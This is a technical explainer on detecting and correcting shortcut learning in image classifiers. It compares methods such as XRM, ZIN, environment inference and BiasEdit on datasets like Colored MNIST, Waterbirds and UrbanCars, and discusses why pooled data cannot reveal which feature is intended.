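Wrong labels can make a model look as if it uses a shortcut when it doesn't. Suppose a model recognises every bird perfectly and ignores the background, but 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong. Among the images labelled "waterbird", its errors would be about 368 landbirds, 95% of them on land, while only about 5% of the images it got right would be on land. All of these errors would come from wrong labels, but they would look like strong evidence that the model relies on the background.

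The following checks would guard against this and the other false alarms:

1. Estimate how many labels are wrong by having people relabel a random sample of the whole dataset. If 10% are wrong and the model flags 11.6%, few of the flags can be real conflicts.
2. Relabel a random sample of the flagged examples, mixed with unflagged ones so that the annotators can't guess which are which. With 100 flagged examples and a true precision of 40%, the estimate will usually be within about 10 points.
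3. Set aside the wrong labels, then name the feature that the remaining errors share. Count how often it occurs among flagged and unflagged examples of the same class.
4. Repeat the flagging with new random seeds and held-out scores, and report how much the lists overlap.
5. Change the suspected feature while leaving the intended one intact, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, and measure how often the prediction changes.

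## When the shortcut is not the easier feature

Identifying the feature that a model's errors share doesn't show whether that feature is a shortcut. The methods so far assume it is, since they train the auxiliary model to rely on whatever it learns first. If the main model should use that easier feature, the auxiliary model's errors are not counterexamples to a shortcut, and giving them extra weight makes the main model worse.

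### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption with four versions of Colored MNIST. Each has two classes (low and high digits) and two colours, instead of ten of each, and neither shape nor colour predicts the label perfectly. One feature matches the label in 75% of the training images and the other in 85%, and either may be the intended feature. In the test images, the unintended feature matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it does far worse than guessing.

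The table compares standard training with XRM (the twin-network method) followed by group DRO. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that uses only the intended feature.

| Intended feature | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Standard training | XRM | Intended feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
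| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

Colour is easier to learn than shape in all four versions. When the intended feature is shape, XRM comes close to the best possible accuracy, and when it is colour, standard training reaches it. So the better method depends on whether the easier feature is the intended one, not on which feature predicts the label better.

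Once the images from different sources are pooled, the first two rows have identical training data, and so do the last two. But the two versions in each pair need opposite treatment.

### Why the pooled data cannot settle the question

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of producing the data in the first two rows. In the first, the label comes from the shape, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The colour is then set to match the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from another. In the second, the label comes from the colour, with 15% of the labels flipped. The shape then matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 70% from another.

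After pooling equal numbers from the two sources, both processes give the same mixture:

| Features that match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

It follows that no procedure can do well on both versions if it sees only the pooled data:

1. The procedure receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. If it involves chance, it produces each possible classifier equally often in both cases.
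2. Shape and colour disagree in most test images, 70% of them if shape is the intended feature and 78% if colour is.
3. On these images, the classifier has to go by one or the other. Going by shape is right for 96% of them in the first test and 2% in the second. Going by colour is right for 4% and 98%.
4. Over all test images, a classifier that uses shape therefore scores 75% and 10%, and one that uses colour scores 10% and 85%.

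Neither more data nor an error set would show which feature is intended. A model that relies on colour misclassifies the 15% of images whose colour doesn't match the label. These images are counterexamples if shape is the intended feature, but mislabelled if colour is. If the main model trains with half of the total weight on these errors, colour matches the label only half the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time. The main model therefore learns shape whichever feature is intended.

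Lin and colleagues ran several methods on this pair. Environment inference estimates which source each image came from, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) is given the source.

| Method | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

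Only the method that knew the sources did well on both versions. This is a cleaner check than the figures from Pezeshki and colleagues, in which XRM scored 71% and 57% on the two test sets. Those scores add up to 128%, but a single classifier's scores can't add up to more than 115%. The two scores must therefore come from networks that differed in something besides the pooled training data, perhaps in their settings.

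### The general result and the missing information

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relation to the label then stays the same when other circumstances change. By their theorem, the distribution of inputs and labels in any such dataset could also have come from another process in which a shortcut is one of the invariant features.

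In the simplest case, the proof swaps the roles of the two features. If *v* is the invariant feature, *s* the shortcut and *y* the label, then

$$P(v)\,P(y\mid v)\,P(s\mid v,y)=P(v,s,y)=P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(v\mid s,y)$$

The left side describes a process that draws the invariant feature first and then the label from it, while the right side describes one that starts with the shortcut and draws the label from that. Both processes give exactly the same data.

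Some of these alternative processes are absurd, since a lake doesn't turn a bird into a duck, but a table of inputs and labels doesn't contain that knowledge. Biased auxiliary models can still work under the theorem, but their success depends on an assumption from outside the data, in this case that the easier feature is the unwanted one.

Knowing the source of each example can supply the missing information. Lin and colleagues show that a less direct clue *z*, such as the time or place of collection, is also enough if it meets two conditions. Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label (its entropy), and ρ(*z*) is a way of splitting the data that depends only on *z*:

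- No such split makes the intended features more informative, so *H*(*y* | *v*, ρ(*z*)) = *H*(*y* | *v*).
- For every shortcut, some split makes it more informative, so *H*(*y* | *s*, ρ(*z*)) is lower than *H*(*y* | *s*).

In the version where shape is the intended feature, knowing the source lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits but leaves the uncertainty given shape at 0.811 bits. The difference is small, but the pooled data contains no substitute for it.

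Their method, ZIN, uses *z* to split the data so that the shortcuts are as unstable as possible, and trains a model that works equally well in each part. They tested it on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, using other annotations of the photographs, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, as *z*. With one annotation, ZIN's lowest test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as standard training. Four annotations raised this to 63.5% and seven to 67.3%, while IRM reached 75.0% with the true sources. Someone still has to choose *z* carefully, because the first condition fails if *z* itself adds information about the label.

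### Inferring the sources from a biased model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), try to recover useful sources, or environments, without such a clue. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually in the standard way, and freeze it.
2. Search for the split of the training data into two environments that most violates invariance for this model.
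3. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

The search in the second step maximises the size of a gradient:

$$\max_q\;\left\lVert\nabla_w\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\right\rVert_{w=1}$$

Φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the frozen model's output for example *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) is the probability of assigning that example to environment *e*. Raising the multiplier *w* makes the model more confident. A large gradient means that a different level of confidence would suit the environment better, so the same model isn't best for both environments.

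Suppose the reference model uses only colour, gives the class it predicts a probability of 85%, and is right on 85% of images. On images it gets right, the loss would fall if the model were more confident, and the gradient is −0.26. On images it gets wrong, the gradient is +1.47. These cancel over the whole dataset, because 0.85 × 0.26 and 0.15 × 1.47 are both 0.22. The split with the largest gradient puts all the correct predictions in one environment and all the errors in the other, so each has a gradient of magnitude 0.22. Splitting by the original sources gives only about 0.04. Environment inference therefore finds the same error set as the other methods if its reference model relies only on the shortcut.

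Creager and colleagues got good results when the reference model relied on the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, with shape as the intended feature, test accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 13.8% for standard training and 65.5% for IRM with the original sources. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% with a reference model trained for one epoch. Reference models trained for longer worked less well.

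They then varied the share of flipped labels. At every share, colour matches 85% of the labels on average, so shape is the better predictor when fewer than 15% are flipped.

| Flipped labels | Environment inference |
|---|---|
| Over 20% | As good as IRM with the original sources, or better |
| 10% to 20% | Worse than IRM but better than standard training |
| Under 10% | Fails, while standard training does well |

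When few labels are flipped, the reference model learns shape, and the split then teaches the new model to ignore shape. The method worked at every noise level when Creager and colleagues used a reference model restricted to colour, so the failure comes from the reference model. The experiment also shows that a model doesn't always learn the easier feature. Colour was presumably equally easy to detect at every noise level, but the reference model learned shape when shape was reliable enough.

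On CivilComments, the reference model was chosen by its effect on worst-group validation accuracy. It gave every comment the same label, so the two environments were the two classes. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, which again suggests that class balance provides most of the benefit on this dataset.

In the same study, Learning from Failure with its default loss scored a misleading 90.0% on the Colored MNIST test, although a model that uses only shape can't exceed about 75%. Its training accuracy was 15.0%. It had learned to answer the opposite of what the colour suggests, which works on this test only because colour matches just 10% of its labels.

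### Several shortcuts at once

There may be more than one easy feature, even if all of them are unwanted. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that making a model less dependent on one shortcut often makes it more dependent on another. Their UrbanCars dataset, described earlier, has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. Li and colleagues used 4,000 training images of each class of car. According to *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024), each class is 95% biased towards its usual background and its usual object.

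If the two shortcuts vary independently, about 7,220 of the 8,000 images follow both. About 380 break only the background shortcut, 380 break only the object shortcut, and 20 break both. An auxiliary model that relied only on the background would flag the 400 images that break the background shortcut and miss the 380 that break only the object shortcut. Giving the flagged images extra weight could make the background useless for predicting the label, but the object would still match 95% of the labels, so the main model could rely on the object instead.

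Alavi saw this with Just Train Twice, which removed the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual background but increased the drop caused by an unusual object to 16.4 points. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 28.4% for standard training, 34.0% for Learning from Failure, 50.6% for environment inference and 55.8% for Just Train Twice. Group DRO, which uses labels for both shortcuts, reached 75.2%.

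Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score of the correct class. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 points, the background 2 and the object 3. A car with its usual background and an unusual object scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model classifies it correctly. If the model stops using the background, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the model gets it wrong. The same change raises the score of a car with both an unusual background and an unusual object from −3 to −1, so one group can get worse even though the worst case improves.

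Alavi confirmed this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds for which only the watermark was unusual. It raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and varying the watermarks too raised it to 98.2%.

One could remove the first shortcut and search again. In one of Alavi's runs, the search found the watermark only after the model had stopped relying on the background. But a method that always treats the next easiest feature as a shortcut will eventually treat the intended feature as one too, and its errors don't indicate when to stop.

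Redundant shortcuts are also hard to detect from wrong predictions. When Alavi put eight shortcuts in each image, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven indicated the same class. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the model's output found all eight. The analysis by Fazla and Hashemi implied that error sets have the same weakness.

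### Training sets without counterexamples

If every training image follows the shortcut, a model that relies on it makes mistakes only on mislabeled images, leaving no useful examples to flag or reweight. The shortcut and the intended feature fit the data equally well.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates counterexamples instead of looking for them. A vision-language model first lists the attributes visible in each image. For each class, the method then picks, from the attributes that make the class more likely, the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. This avoids picking rare attributes. If only one image in the dataset shows snow, snow predicts that image's class perfectly but provides almost no information about the classes of the other images.

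An image editor then changes either the attribute or the class. If most of the young people in a dataset are women, the editor can turn a young woman into a young man and keep the label "young", or turn her into an old woman and change the label to "old". The classifier trains on the original and edited images together. Seo and colleagues report that this works well even when every training image follows the shortcut.

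This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the pretrained models add outside knowledge. That knowledge may still not be enough to pick the right attribute. The method excludes the attribute that names the class, but grey hair could be as informative about age as gender is. If the method picked grey hair and edited it away, the classifier would learn to ignore a legitimate sign of age.

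The edits can fail as well. In Alavi's experiments, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. An edit that alters the intended feature but keeps the old label can do more damage. Alavi proves that, under certain conditions, a single such edit can make a linear classifier ignore the intended feature completely. For this to happen, the classifier must fit every training example and a remaining shortcut must match every label. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit lowered worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalizing large weights made the classifier more tolerant of bad edits. In the theory, a single real counterexample to the remaining shortcut is enough to prevent the total failure.

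### Are easy features usually unwanted?

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and don't claim that XRM suits every dataset. They recommend it for tasks where the model should ignore the feature it learns fastest, which they say is often a shortcut. XRM's results on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks are only weak evidence for this, because researchers chose or built those datasets to contain a harmful shortcut.

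Datasets without a planted shortcut provide a better test. Pezeshki and colleagues repeated their PACS experiment, described earlier, on four other image collections, each from several sources, such as different camera locations. In all five collections, accuracy on the hardest source was 1.3 to 4.8 points higher with XRM's groups than with standard training, and in three it was also higher than with human labels for the sources. But only the PACS experiment included random groups as a control, and none of the experiments shows which features the models stopped using.

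Lin and colleagues got mixed results on three tasks: identifying land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents, the smiling task, and predicting the relative prices of houses built after 1950 from those of older houses. The last two rows give the worst result over several test sets.

| Task | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Environment inference | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
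| Land cover, accuracy | 58.3% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Smiling, accuracy | 47.6% | 44.4% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| House prices, squared error (lower is better) | 0.67 | – | 1.39 | 0.48 |

Both methods that depend on a biased model helped with land cover, where Lin and colleagues suspect the reference model learned the shortcuts as intended. On the smiling task, one helped slightly and the other made performance worse. Environment inference doubled the error on house prices. The assumption that easy features are unwanted therefore holds for some real tasks, but not reliably enough to use without checking.

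A small amount of data from new circumstances may be enough to check which feature to use. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of change that people expect in practice, and choosing a reference model that does much worse on it than on the training data. In the Colored MNIST example, ten labelled test images in which shape and colour disagree would almost certainly show which feature is intended. About 96% of the labels on such images match the shape if shape is the intended feature, compared with 2% if colour is.
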